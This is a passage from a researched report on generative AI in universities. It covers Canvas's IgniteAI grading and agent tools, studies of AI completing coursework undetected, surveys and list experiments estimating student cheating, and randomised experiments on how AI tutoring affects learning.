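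The confusion comes from the name IgniteAI, which covers a family of tools. Instructure says in a press release that the family automates "rubric generation, content alignment and grading". A separate tool, Grading Assistance, does the grading. Instructure made it generally available worldwide on April 18, 2026, five weeks after the agent, and colleges have to switch it on.

| Canvas tool | What AI does | What it leaves to the instructor |
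|---|---|---|
| IgniteAI Agent | Writes course material, changes dates, finds and messages students | Approving each action; all grading |
| Grading Assistance | Suggests a rating and comment for each criterion | Reviewing and submitting the marks |
| Summaries for Discussions | Condenses each thread | Replying and grading |
| Discussion Insights Dashboard | Flags how relevant and thoughtful posts are | Replying and grading |

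Grading Assistance does not check facts or sources. Instructure also warns that the tool has only limited defences against manipulation, ignores anything the rubric leaves out, and suits essays better than questions with a single correct answer.

### Class discussion

In a typical online discussion, students post a paragraph or two about a reading and reply to a couple of classmates. The post makes them put the reading into their own words, which is the kind of practice that helped people remember in the memory experiments. The reply gives them practice that is harder to get from any other assignment, because they have to work out what somebody else thinks, decide whether they agree, and say so to a person who may answer back. In a course with no live meetings, the discussion board may also be the only place where students encounter each other.

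Mills has tried Comet and Atlas on Canvas discussions as well as quizzes, and Einstein's website offered discussion posts as part of its service. Mills also describes a plausible case in which a teacher builds a chatbot and asks students to talk with it and reflect on what they learned, and a student has an agent do both.

Delegating a discussion post to an agent takes up the time of whoever answers it, whereas delegating an essay mostly affects the student who does it. Suppose that 30 percent of a class delegate their posts and replies to agents, and that everyone replies to classmates at random. Students would then write both the post and the reply in 49 percent of exchanges (0.7 × 0.7). Agents would write at least one side of the other 51 percent, including the 9 percent of all exchanges in which they write both. A conscientious student who begins to suspect this has less reason to write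 a careful reply, so discussion could deteriorate faster than other coursework.

Instructors can also delegate their part in online discussions. UPCEA's *Online*, a column from an American association for online and continuing education, predicted in 2025 that by the end of that fall term agents would be reviewing posts and adding follow-up questions every day, with the instructor's approval. Canvas now has many of the features this would require. AI Productivity lists reviewing discussion posts as one of IgniteAI Agent's tasks. According to Harvard Division of Continuing Education's *Canvas* (2026), the Discussion Insights Dashboard rates posts for relevance and thoughtfulness, although only staff see the ratings and they don't affect grades. Grading Assistance can suggest marks for a graded discussion. Even the basic package that the Stevens Institute of Technology chose includes discussion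 summaries.

Together, these tools would allow a discussion in which one agent posts, another replies, a dashboard rates both posts as thoughtful, and another program suggests full marks. All of these tools exist, but the demonstrations cover them one at a time rather than together in a class.

The demonstrations also don't show how much other students would lose if agents joined class discussions. Answering a good argument is useful practice whoever wrote it, and an agent's post may be better argued than the average classmate's. An instructor's agent that asks each student a sharp follow-up question might improve on a board where nobody replies until the night before the deadline. But students also learn from discussion how other people think, including how they misunderstand things, and they can't learn that from an agent's post. Researchers could test how much this matters by having some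 students discuss a text with each other and others with agents, then asking everyone to respond, unaided, to a new argument from a real person. If both groups did equally well, the reasons for protecting discussion would have more to do with company and trust than with learning.

### Whole courses, and whether markers notice

A video of an agent completing one quiz doesn't show the quizzes it would have failed. Borges, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) tested AI on a large share of the coursework and exams at EPFL, their technical university in Lausanne, Switzerland. For *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?*, they collected 5,579 questions in English and French from the exams, assignments and exercises of 50 science and engineering courses. About three in five questions were multiple-choice. The researchers gave the questions to GPT-4 and to GPT-3.5, a weaker model that was then free to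 use.

To imitate a student who knows nothing about the subject, they put each question to the model in eight different ways and took the most common answer. GPT-4 got 65.8 percent right, and GPT-3.5 got 52.2 percent. With a pass mark of 50 percent, the models would have passed these shares of the courses:

| | Multiple-choice questions | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 70% | 50% |
| GPT-4 | 89% | 77% |

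GPT-4's pass rate depended heavily on the pass mark. When Borges and colleagues raised the mark to 70 percent, GPT-4 passed only 38 percent of the courses on multiple-choice questions. Across nine degree programmes, it passed 80 to 100 percent of the sampled core courses at the lower mark and 27 to 57 percent at the higher one. It did best in the largest classes, with around 300 students or more, where instructors are least likely to notice its use.

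At least one of GPT-4's eight attempts was right for 85.1 percent of the questions. Borges and colleagues treat this as roughly what a student could score who can recognise a correct answer but not produce one. The figure is probably too high, since eight attempts at a multiple-choice question will sometimes include the right option by luck. Still, it suggests that a student with a little knowledge could earn high marks by using an AI system.

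The study left out projects, which count for much of the grade in some courses, and many of its questions came from exams, where supervised students could not have used GPT-4. The results show how exposed these courses would be if students did all the work unsupervised, but they do not estimate how many degrees a student could have obtained in Lausanne by cheating.

GPT-4 also graded the study's open-ended answers, including its own. Where people graded the same answers, GPT-4's grades were about 2.75 percent higher on average, a difference too small to change the result.

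Making the questions harder had a limited effect. GPT-4's accuracy was 38 percentage points lower on questions that bachelor's instructors rated very hard than on those they rated very easy, but only 11.5 points lower on hard questions than on easy ones. Students tend to do worst on the same difficult questions, so an exam hard enough for GPT-4 to fail may also fail much of the class.

The EPFL markers knew that the answers came from AI. In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Peter Scarfe and colleagues (2024) tested markers who didn't know, at the University of Reading in England. They submitted answers written entirely by AI to the online exams of five undergraduate psychology modules, under the names of invented students. The markers failed to flag 94 percent of them. On average, the AI answers scored half a grade higher than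 those of real students, which is about five marks because British degree classes are ten marks apart.

This was one subject at one university. Markers with a stack of scripts and no reason for suspicion will miss things they would catch if they were looking, but most marking happens under those conditions. The result also fits the pass-rate example, in which even a perfect grader couldn't help.

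Gokul Puthumanaillam and Melkior Ornik tested ChatGPT on a whole engineering course at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. It passed but hardly improved. If it began with 90 percent on the homework, it finished the semester with 90 or 92, according to the university's *Using ChatGPT, students might pass a course, but with a cost*. An instructor could easily mistake this record for that of a strong, steady student.

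Since then the exceptions have been disappearing. *How I changed teaching after AI managed to do all my homework* (Kästner, 2026) describes a course on building software around machine-learning models. In about 2021, before ChatGPT, GPT-3 wrote passing answers to the course's reading quizzes without being given the reading. Five years later, agents could do every assignment, even though the course is mainly about weighing trade-offs, anticipating risks and working in teams.

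The MIT committee reached a similar finding about a whole undergraduate curriculum, including essays, maths and science problems, proofs and code, according to The Next Web's *MIT report says AI can complete almost any undergraduate assignment it sets*. The inclusion of proofs matters because GPT-4 had done worst at EPFL in courses with a lot of mathematical derivation. The committee describes AI's responses as "credible" and "reasonable" rather than giving a test score, so the improvement over the 65.8 percent can't be calculated. But an instructor who still relies on the 2024 results will underestimate how much coursework AI can do.

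### What is possible and what is common

These demonstrations have worked often enough to establish that agents can do the coursework for many courses, and that instructors can have AI prepare, review and mark much of the same work. They don't show how many people do this. Palmer (2026), in *Higher Ed's AI Integration Overhyped, New Data Shows*, reports that when Instructure ranked the external tools that colleges and universities most often connect to Canvas, no AI tool made the top 100. This suggests some of the excitement is overstated, but the ranking misses most of the relevant use, because a student's agentic browser needs no such connection and IgniteAI is built into Canvas.

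The demonstrations also cannot measure lost learning, because nobody in them was trying to learn. Mills did not need practice in the work Comet did, and the Reading researchers' students were fictitious. Measuring that loss requires experiments in which real students study with or without AI and then take a test without it.

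## Surveys and usage records: how often students and instructors delegate

### How much of the work AI does

Nearly all students say they use AI, but only about one in eight say they have handed in AI-written text without editing it. These figures come from *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*, for which Stephenson and Armstrong (2026) surveyed 1,054 full-time undergraduates in the UK in December 2025 on behalf of the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank. Of these students, 95 percent had used AI for something that academic year. That question covered jobs and hobbies as well as study, and its examples included Google Translate and YouTube's automatic captions, so the 95 percent figure covers much more than delegated coursework.

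Almost as many, 94 percent, had used generative AI to prepare assessed work, but most of what they described was closer to tutoring use than to delegation. The survey asked "which of the following have you ever done?", and students could tick several answers:

| Use of AI for assessed work | Had done it, 2025 | Had done it, 2026 | Think it acceptable, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining concepts | 58% | 61% | 58% |
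| Summarising an article | 47% | 49% | 50% |
| Generating text, then editing it | 25% | 25% | 23% |
| Generating text, then editing it with a digital tool | 18% | 17% | 22% |
| Putting AI text directly into the work | 8% | 12% | 15% |

The last three rows can't be added up because the answers overlap, so somewhere between 25 and 54 percent of students had let AI write at least some text for an assignment. The bottom row, which is the closest to full delegation, was 3 percent in 2024, so it is growing quickly from a low base. But no answer on the list mentions agents, and a student who once pasted in a single sentence ticks the same box as one who has had an agent write and submit every essay since September.

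Even an exact description of what the AI did may not show whether a student delegated. Yao calls it "substitution" when AI performs the operation the assignment is meant to assess, and points out that the same use can be support in one task and substitution in another. For example, a history student who has AI translate a source can still build the argument, but in a French course the translation may be the assignment.

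In a survey published by Paustian and Slinger in 2024 and cited in *Adapting University Policies for Generative AI* (2025), 7 percent of students admitted to having AI write entire assignments, and 39 percent admitted to using it for exam or quiz questions. Students were apparently much more willing to delegate a quiz than an essay, and the survey predates free browsers that can take a quiz for them. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (Contractor and Reyes, 2025) found that AI users at one selective American college often worked with AI and also often had it do the work for them.

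Use also varies widely between campuses. In *Research paper* (2026), Eleanor Henricksen and John Gallagher report that 84 percent of the students they surveyed at an unnamed university in spring 2026 used generative AI at least once a week. St. Olaf College's *2026 Generative AI Use and Perceptions Student Survey* (2026) asked how often students had used a tool such as ChatGPT that school year. Thirteen percent answered "often" or "very often", and 28 percent had never used one, including nearly half of the humanities majors. Some of the gap comes from the wording, since a student who uses ChatGPT once a week might well call that "sometimes", but the wording can't account for the 28 percent who had never used such a tool.

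The largest survey, and one of the oldest, took place in spring 2024, when Igor Chirikov of the University of California, Berkeley, and colleagues at Cornell and in Sydney surveyed more than 95,000 undergraduates at 20 American research universities. About two-thirds had used generative AI, and almost 40 percent used it at least monthly. According to an interview by Berkeley's Maya L. Kapoor, at least 9 percent of the users had cheated with it, which works out to about 6 percent of all the students. *Science* published the results in May 2026, and by then Chirikov felt that the survey came "from a past life already". Times Higher Education's *Why timing matters for research into students’ GenAI misuse* (2026) also raises the problem of results being out of date by the time they are published.

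In Chirikov's study, 7 percent of students who used AI monthly had cheated with it, compared with 26 percent of daily users. Chirikov doesn't know whether frequent use leads to cheating or whether students inclined to cheat use AI more. But many more students now use AI every week than at the time of the study, so the overall rate of cheating with it has probably risen, unless the new frequent users are less inclined to cheat than the earlier ones were.

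### Why students understate it

Students who admit to cheating risk failing or being expelled and gain nothing in return. Making a survey anonymous helps less than one might hope. In an anonymous survey of 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago, 60 percent said they used AI, but 90 percent thought the average student there did, according to The Hechinger Report. Alex Kale, one of the researchers, attributes the gap to shame, because students don't want classmates to think they can't do the work.

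*Measuring Changes in Instructor Class Design and Student Learning After the Release* (2026) builds an index of underreporting from the gap between how much students say they use AI and how much they say their peers do. But students may also be wrong about their peers. They hear people talking about ChatGPT and see it open on laptops in the library, which could lead them to overestimate its use, just as students have long overestimated how much their peers drink for similar reasons. A 30-point gap could reflect lying, misperception, or any mixture of the two.

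Students also disagree about what cheating is. Newton (2025), in *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?*, asked British undergraduates to describe what they had done. One, who is dyslexic, had AI turn research notes into a first draft, edited it heavily, and called this cheating. Another had ChatGPT write an essay plan and said this was not cheating. A third counted asking questions when stuck as cheating. Of roughly 180 comments, 44 were about planning and only 29 described having AI produce most of what the student submitted. A survey that asks about "cheating" therefore counts some students who did most of the work themselves and misses others who did very little of it. In Stephenson and Armstrong's survey, 15 percent thought it acceptable to put AI text directly into assessed work, so some who do this would presumably say they had not cheated.

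### Asking without asking

Researchers can deal with the fear of being caught, though not with the confusion, by making it impossible to tell who has confessed. They usually do this with a list experiment, such as the one Nguyen and Goto (2024) describe in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, run at a Vietnamese university in May 2023. Some students saw four harmless statements: that they had served on the class management board, had received a top mark in a subject, planned to take a summer course, and planned to do a master's degree. Other students, chosen at random, saw the same four and a fifth, that they had cheated in assignments or tests by using ChatGPT. Students reported only how many of the statements they saw were true.

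Suppose each group has ten students. The first group's answers add up to 18, an average of 1.8, and the second group's add up to 20, an average of 2.0. Random assignment should make the groups alike in everything else, so the extra 0.2 per student comes from the fifth statement, and about two of the ten students in the second group have cheated. Nobody can tell which two, because a student who answers "3" may have a top mark, a summer course and plans for a master's.

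With only ten students per group, luck would swamp the result. If one more person in the second group happened to be planning a summer course, the estimate would jump from 20 to 30 percent. Nguyen and Goto had about 460 in each group and found averages of 1.821 and 2.058, a difference of 0.237, or 23.7 percent. They also asked the first group outright whether they had cheated with ChatGPT. Newton followed the same design in August 2024, with six harmless statements and a paid online panel:

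| | Admitted it when asked directly | Estimate from the list experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Goto, Vietnam, 2023 | 9.6% | 23.7% |
| Newton, UK, 2024 | 8.9% | 21.9% |

In both countries, the indirect estimate is about two and a half times the direct one. Of the students questioned directly in Newton's study, another 9.4 percent said they had used AI but didn't know whether it was cheating. Some of them may have counted the statement as true when it was hidden in a list.

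The method keeps each student's answer secret but makes the estimates less precise. Based on the standard errors, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 37 percent in Vietnam and from 9 to 35 percent in the UK. The method also fails to protect anyone to whom every statement applies, because answering with the highest possible number reveals that they cheated. Newton addressed this by offering "0 or 7" as a single answer, so that a student to whom every statement applied, including the one about cheating, couldn't be distinguished from a student to whom none did.

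Nguyen and Goto ran the same comparison on whether students intended to cheat with ChatGPT in the future and found almost no gap. When asked directly, 22.5 percent said they did, and the list method gave 21.6 percent. Students apparently hid past cheating but not plans to cheat, perhaps because universities don't punish plans. This makes the higher figure for past cheating more believable, since the method did not inflate every answer.

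Another technique is randomised response. In a common version, each student secretly flips a coin, says "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails. Among 100 students, about 50 will say yes because of the coin. If 60 say yes, then about 10 of the other 50, or 20 percent, have cheated. *Student (Mis)Use of Generative AI Tools for University-Related Tasks* (Reiter, Joerling and colleagues, 2025) applied randomised response to unauthorised AI use in exams among students at a large European university. Drawing on that study and Nguyen and Goto's, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of college students who have used AI to cheat at 20 to 34 percent. It adds that nobody knows whether these students did it once or all the time.

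That range is a better guide than the 9 or 10 percent who admit it, but indirect questions don't always produce high numbers. Chirikov's team also used indirect questions and got a figure of 9 percent of users. Chirikov considers this conservative, because students had to recognise that they had broken the rules. The study covered selective research universities, which may differ from the others in ways that a survey method can't correct for.

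Rismanchian and colleagues note that, in direct surveys, high school students admit to using AI dishonestly at about the same rates that surveys recorded for cheating before ChatGPT. The researchers doubt that students' behaviour has been so stable, and their own records from ALEKS, an online maths program, show a sharp fall in the time high school students spend on word problems.

### What instructors hand over

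University teachers report using AI less than students do. *Are they just delegating?* (Albers, Strauß and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey across 20 countries in which 41 percent of university teachers used AI at least monthly and about a third had never used it. Teachers in this and other surveys mention using it to look up information, find ideas, prepare materials and give feedback. Such figures don't distinguish an instructor who has AI fix the grammar in a syllabus from one who submits every mark it suggests unread.

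Beginning in May 2025, Albers and colleagues asked 236 teachers and students at German universities the same questions about six tasks: looking up information, searching the literature, writing, coding, translating and making visuals. For each task, respondents moved a slider between "100% me" and "100% AI". Students placed it about 16 points closer to AI than teachers did, and about 19 points closer for writing. Translation was the only task for which teachers used AI more often than students.

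The six tasks did not include grading, since students don't do any, so we can't use the comparison to tell how much grading instructors delegate. The averages also don't show how delegation is distributed, which matters for the loop. An average AI share of 30 percent of the writing could mean that everyone gets a little help or that three people in ten hand over everything. The sample may not be representative either. Only about one in nine of the 1,091 teachers who opened the survey were included in the analysis, and the students came from a paid online panel whose members may be unusually comfortable with technology.

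Usage records would avoid some of these problems because they capture what people do with AI rather than what they later admit to. Albers and colleagues recommend combining them with surveys. But logs may not show whether a student submitted the essay a chatbot wrote, or whether an instructor read the essays before approving an AI grader's marks. An LMS could record how long an instructor had each essay open before approving the marks, which would be a cruder measure than a survey question but much harder to fake.

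The German survey's most useful result is that students and teachers both tended to overestimate how much the other side delegated to AI. Their guesses missed by about 26 points on average, even though Albers and colleagues rewarded accurate ones with payments to students and charity donations in teachers' names. Students assumed that teachers used AI about as much as they did themselves. In the game between student and instructor, each side gives up once it thinks the other probably has, so overestimates like these could push a course towards an AI-to-AI loop even if neither side's actual behaviour justified it.

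The guesses may not be overestimates, though. Albers and colleagues compared each group's guesses with what the other group reported about itself, and the list experiments give good reason to think that students underreport their AI use, so some teachers who seemed too suspicious may have been right.

### Why the two rates can't be multiplied

Albers and colleagues surveyed students and instructors, but not in the same courses, so their results don't show how often both delegate the same assignment, which an AI-to-AI loop requires. Multiplying the two delegation rates gives the overlap only if they are statistically independent. In that case, if students delegated 25 percent of essays and AI graded 20 percent of essays, AI would both write and grade 5 percent.

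Take ten courses of 40 students, each of whom writes one essay. AI does the grading in two of the courses, and students delegate 100 of the 400 essays. All three rows below fit those numbers:

| Where the 100 delegated essays are | Essays that AI both writes and grades | Share of all essays |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over the ten courses | 20 | 5% |
| All 80 essays in the AI-graded courses, 20 elsewhere | 80 | 20% |
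| Only in the eight courses that a person grades | 0 | 0% |

The true figure is probably above 5 percent. In a large online course with no live meetings, students have a good opportunity to delegate and an overloaded instructor has a strong reason to. If students also react to AI grading by caring less, student and instructor delegation will coincide even more often. Some instructors who suspect their students of using AI surely respond by grading more carefully, which could make the two coincide less often.

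Real survey figures are even less suited to multiplication than these invented ones. Multiplying the 12 percent in the British survey by the 41 percent of university teachers who use AI monthly gives 4.9 percent, which isn't an estimate of anything. The 12 percent are students who have put AI text into assessed work at least once. If each of them did so in one assignment out of ten, 1.2 percent of assignments would contain it. The teachers may mostly be using AI for things other than grading.

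Researchers need to survey students and instructors in the same courses about the same assignment, with a list experiment for each group. It would also help to ask why they delegated. Among the British students, 45 percent said that saving time made them more likely to use AI, while only 14 percent gave other students' use as a reason. These answers fit David Ross's version of the loop, in which everyone is too busy, better than one in which people react to each other. But the survey didn't offer "my lecturers use it" as an answer, so it could not have detected a reaction to instructors.

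### Who is allowed to use it

Brian Stone's *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) found, in a sample of 733, that undergraduates tend to feel more nervous than excited about AI. In the British survey, students directed much of their resentment at other students. One student who writes without AI complained, "They’re scoring higher for not even doing their own work, it’s not fair." Nineteen percent said that unfairness to students who don't use AI made them less likely to use it.

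The countermeasures also burden honest students. Fear of an accusation was the most common reason for avoiding AI, at 42 percent, down from 53 percent a year earlier. Several students who don't use AI for their essays still worried about detectors, and one described avoiding certain words in case they looked machine-written. Others complained that their exams had become harder, with no extra support. In interviews that Albers and colleagues cite, students also feared penalties for admitting to AI use.

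In 2025, the *New York Times* reported that American students were complaining of hypocrisy when instructors used AI but students were not allowed to. Albers and colleagues suggest that students who believe their teachers rely on AI may feel more justified in using it for assignments. They propose that teachers disclose what AI has done for them and in some cases supply the chat records, as many teachers now ask their students to do.

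The charge of hypocrisy is weak when an instructor uses AI to draft a quiz or tidy up slides. The course exists to teach the student, who loses practice by delegating, and the instructor already knows the material. The charge is much stronger for grading. A student spends a weekend on an essay partly because they expect somebody to read it. An instructor who delegates grading but forbids students to delegate their work is asking them to keep up their half of an arrangement that the instructor has dropped.

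## Experiments on what students learn when AI helps or does the work

### What random assignment adds

Students who delegate a lot of their work to AI may do badly in exams because they delegated, or they may delegate because they were already struggling and would have done badly anyway. Surveys and usage records can't separate the two explanations, but researchers can by choosing at random which students get AI. The two groups should then start out with similar shares of struggling students, so any later gap in their scores comes from the AI or from chance.

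Experiments that randomly assign students to work with or without AI can show how it affects learning only if all the students are then tested without it. In one large school experiment, AI raised students' scores while they had it but lowered them as soon as it was taken away.

### Maths classes in Turkey

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested two AI tutors on nearly 1,000 students at a large Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. Their paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, appeared in a journal in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. About fifty classes took part in four 90-minute sessions, covering about 15 percent of the term's maths. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic, and the students worked through practice problems and then sat a closed-book exam without laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and the practice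 and the exam both counted towards students' grades.

The classes differed only in what students could use during practice. Some had just their books and notes. Others had GPT Base, a ChatGPT-like chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4, with the current problem and an instruction to help the student solve it. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with much longer instructions. Teachers had supplied the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes, and GPT-4 was instructed to give hints but never the full solution. One problem was to find the line through a given point parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. If a student asked for the answer, GPT Base would usually give an equation, while GPT Tutor would ask where the student was stuck.

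The researchers assigned whole classes to each version. This works nearly as well as assigning individual students, because the school itself puts students into classes at random. (It doesn't do this for honours classes, which the main results leave out.) The table gives scores out of 100, adding the estimated effect of each tool to the average of the classes without AI:

| | Practice, with any help allowed | Exam, unaided |
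|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 percent but lowered exam scores by 17 percent, a drop of 5.4 points, or about 0.19 SD. GPT Tutor, which gave hints, more than doubled practice scores and left exam scores almost unchanged. The hints prevented the harm but produced no measurable gain on the exam, so a school that looked only at practice scores would have greatly overestimated how much GPT Tutor helped students learn.

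GPT Base could have harmed learning in two ways. It might have taught students wrong methods, since GPT-4 was right only 51 percent of the time when Bastani and colleagues asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each of 57 practice problems. Or students might have copied the answers instead of practicing. GPT Tutor both had the correct solutions and withheld them from students, so comparing the two tools can't show which mattered.

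The pattern of errors suggests that students copied GPT-4's answers. The researchers found no sign that students did especially badly on exam problems when GPT-4 tended to get the matching practice problems wrong through faulty reasoning, as would be expected if that reasoning had misled them. GPT-4's arithmetic errors also lowered practice scores about as much as its reasoning errors did, although high school students know enough arithmetic to catch such errors if they read the solutions. Students' most common message to GPT Base was a request for the answer.

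Students who used GPT Base didn't realize they had learned less than the others, and those who used GPT Tutor wrongly believed they had done better in the exam. Both groups were overconfident, like the rereaders in the memory experiments. The exam came at the end of the same lesson, so nobody knows whether the gap in scores would have lasted a month.

### Thirty-five minutes with ChatGPT

Contractor and Reyes got nearly the opposite result at Middlebury College, an American liberal arts college, in spring 2025. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes in a computer lab to study one topic (blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing technique CRISPR) and write an essay of about 500 words on it. Students in one lab could use AI and had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, already open on their screens. Students in a parallel lab could use the web but not AI. Everyone then took a five-question test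 without help. About a week later, they came back to answer ten more questions and write another essay, again without help. The researchers hadn't told them about this follow-up, and only 5 percent had looked anything up in the meantime.

On the first test, students without AI got 56.3 percent of the questions right, and those allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher, a gain of 0.28 standard deviations (SD). A week later, students without AI got 50.0 percent, and those allowed AI scored 3.9 points higher, or 0.21 SD. The later gain is less certain, because a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time if AI made no difference. Graders who didn't know which students had used AI also rated the AI group's unaided essays 0.24 SD higher, with similar uncertainty.

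These figures measure the effect of allowing students to use AI. About 30 percent of the students allowed to use it never used the ChatGPT account. If the whole gain came from the other 70 percent, the immediate effect on them was about 0.41 SD (0.28 ÷ 0.7, calculated from unrounded figures).

Students in the AI lab broke the rules more often during the first test, by 5.6 percentage points according to the proctors and by 9.6 according to the students' later admissions. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this rule-breaking, rather than learning, accounts for roughly a fifth of the first gain. When they excluded everyone who admitted to breaking the rules, the effect fell to 0.15 SD. In the second session, the proctors saw no violations and no student admitted to any, so the later result, although noisier, is better evidence that these students had learned something.

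The most likely reason is that the students allowed to use AI spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching, though both groups spent about 33 minutes on the task. They also enjoyed the work more. ChatGPT took over some of the drafting, and the students, who had nothing else to do, spent the time they saved on the topic. In their chat logs, they most often asked it to explain a concept.

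These students judged AI's benefit more accurately than the Turkish students did, at least after trying it. Those who had not had AI thought it would have added 25.5 points to their own score on the later test. Those who had used it, or could have, estimated a benefit of 3.0 points, close to the actual 3.9.

### The seven who let AI write

To find out whether the type of use mattered, Contractor and Reyes had a research assistant read the conversations. Of the students who used ChatGPT, 61 percent worked with it as a tutor, 27 percent mixed tutoring with delegation, and 9 percent simply had it do the work. That 9 percent was seven students. The table shows how far each group's average was above or below that of the students without AI, in standard deviations:

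| Use of AI | Students | Test, same day | Essay, with AI | Test, a week later | Essay, a week later, unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a tutor | 46 | +0.34 | +0.09 | +0.24 | +0.23 |
| Both | 20 | +0.58 | +0.89 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| To do the work | 7 | +0.29 | +1.50 | −0.24 | −0.14 |

The bottom row is a small example of hollowed-out learning. The seven students handed in by far the best essays, but they showed no benefit when they wrote on their own a week later.

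But this comparison is not randomised, because students were randomly assigned access to AI but chose how to use it. Five of the seven were men, compared with about a quarter of those who used AI as a tutor. The seven also had higher college grades and spent less time on the task. A student who finds carbon capture dull might both delegate the essay and forget the reading, and would have forgotten it just as fast without ChatGPT. A fair test would compare the seven with students in the other lab who would have delegated if they could, but nobody can identify those students.

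Seven people is also very few, and the data from the later test are compatible with anything from a loss of about 1 SD to a gain of about 0.5 SD. The number of delegators depends on how one reads the conversations. In their July 2026 version, Contractor and Reyes classed 32 percent of AI users as having AI do the work. The delegators' essay advantage disappeared in that version too, which is reassuring, but the average gain after a week was 5.1 points instead of 3.9.

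Better evidence comes from experiments that randomise how students are steered towards using the same AI. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments, including the Turkish one. In four of them, students steered towards using the AI as a tutor scored between 0.13 and 0.78 SD higher on later tests. The methods included withholding answers, having students take notes, and giving them a set sequence of prompts. In one of the other two, a specially built tutor taught students no more than ordinary ChatGPT did. In the other, written guidance led students to paste in fewer questions but did not raise their exam scores.

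### A physics lesson, a programming library and a surprise test

The most impressive result for AI comes from a tutor that could do very little of a student's work. Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, taught 194 Harvard students two physics lessons, one on surface tension and one on fluid flow. In the first week, one group studied at home with the AI tutor while the other had the lesson in class, and in the second week they swapped. The class was a demanding comparison because it used active learning, in which students work on problems during the lesson, and this usually works better than an ordinary lecture.

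The median score was 2.75 before the lessons, 3.5 after the class and 4.5 after the tutor, so the gain with the tutor was more than twice as large. Kestin and colleagues put the effect at 0.63 SD, and perhaps as much as 1.3 after allowing for students who were already near the top of the scale. The median student spent only 49 minutes with the tutor, compared with 60 in class. However, the researchers had 174 scores from after the class but only 142 from after the tutor. If the missing students were the less diligent ones, the comparison overstates the tutor's advantage.

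Like the Turkish tutors, this one ran on GPT-4, and it also had worked solutions built in. It took students through each part of each problem in order. This tutor produced a large gain where GPT Tutor produced none, probably because the comparison groups did different things. In Turkey, students without AI spent the practice period solving problems very like those in the exam, which is hard to improve on. At Harvard, the alternative was a class that moved at one speed for everybody. The study, published in a journal as *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), is good evidence that AI can teach, but it doesn't show what happens when a student has an essay due and a chatbot that will write it.

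Programmers are closer to that position, because they can have AI write the code they are supposed to be learning to write. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar library, a collection of ready-made code, and randomly gave some of them an AI assistant. Those who used the assistant scored 17 percent lower on a later test without AI, according to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), and had not finished significantly faster. Developers who delegated to the AI had the lowest scores, while those who asked it to explain its code did better, although here too they had chosen for themselves how to use it.

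The Turkish students also lost 17 percent, but measured in standard deviations, the developers' loss was nearly four times as large (0.74 SD) because the developers' scores were much closer together.

In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, Barcaui randomly assigned 120 business students in Brazil to study topics in artificial intelligence either with ChatGPT or by traditional means, then gave them a surprise test after a much longer delay of 45 days. The ChatGPT group scored 57.5 percent and the other group 68.5 percent, a difference of 0.68 SD.

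The published statistics imply that only about 85 of the 120 students took the test, which makes the result less alarming. If strong students in the ChatGPT group or weak students in the other group were more likely to miss it, the true gap is smaller. Students also studied in their own way. PsyPost, reporting on the trial, noted that such tools can speed up initial learning, so the ChatGPT group may have forgotten more partly because they had spent less time on the topic.

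### When an agent does the work

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested whether people understand work that an agent has done for them. They asked 54 computer science students, most of them graduate students, to build a web version of noughts and crosses with a larger board and altered rules. Some students, chosen at random, had an agent that edited their files directly and prompted them to accept or reject each change. The others had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and never gave more than five lines of generic code at a time, so they had to write the game themselves or adapt what it gave them.

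The students next answered twelve unannounced questions about their own code. They had to identify which functions it contained, explain what a given piece was for, and predict the effect of changing it. They then had 20 minutes to add features such as a reset button, with only the limited chatbot to help.

Students with the agent built a better game in less time but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions. They were slightly better at adding the new features, but only because they started from a more complete game. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had written their own code did better.

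The experiment also tested whether grades become less informative about what students know, which few others do. Students who already knew more about web programming built better games with the chatbot, but prior knowledge made no detectable difference among students with the agent, because nearly all of them did well. An instructor marking the games could therefore have told strong students from weak ones only in the chatbot group, whereas the questions about the code still separated them in both groups. The Turkish results show a milder version of this, since both AI tools narrowed the spread of practice scores but not of exam scores.

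Both groups had some AI, so the comparison doesn't show how either would have done without it. The questions tested whether students understood one particular program, which Balepur and colleagues distinguish from learning to program. The agent was also modest by current standards. Students prompted it about six times on average and could inspect every change, so they were far more involved than a student who tells an agentic browser to do this week's assignments.

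*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports a similar split with an ordinary chatbot. Students with ChatGPT scored 89 percent on a set of coding tasks, compared with 69 percent for students without AI. Just after submitting, 12 of the 29 ChatGPT users could not recall a single line of their code, compared with 1 of the 26 other students. Programmers don't need to recall exact lines, so I wouldn't give the recall result too much weight.

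ChatGPT reduced practice time more on a harder task than on the easiest one. Both groups spent about four minutes on the easiest task, but on the harder one the students without AI worked for 11.4 minutes and the ChatGPT users for 5.9.

### Why the results clash

Effects here are on tests taken without the AI, in standard deviations:

| Experiment | What AI mostly did | Study time | When the test came | Effect |
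|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | Gave answers | Class session | Same session | −0.19 |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Tutor | Gave hints | Class session | Same session | About 0 |
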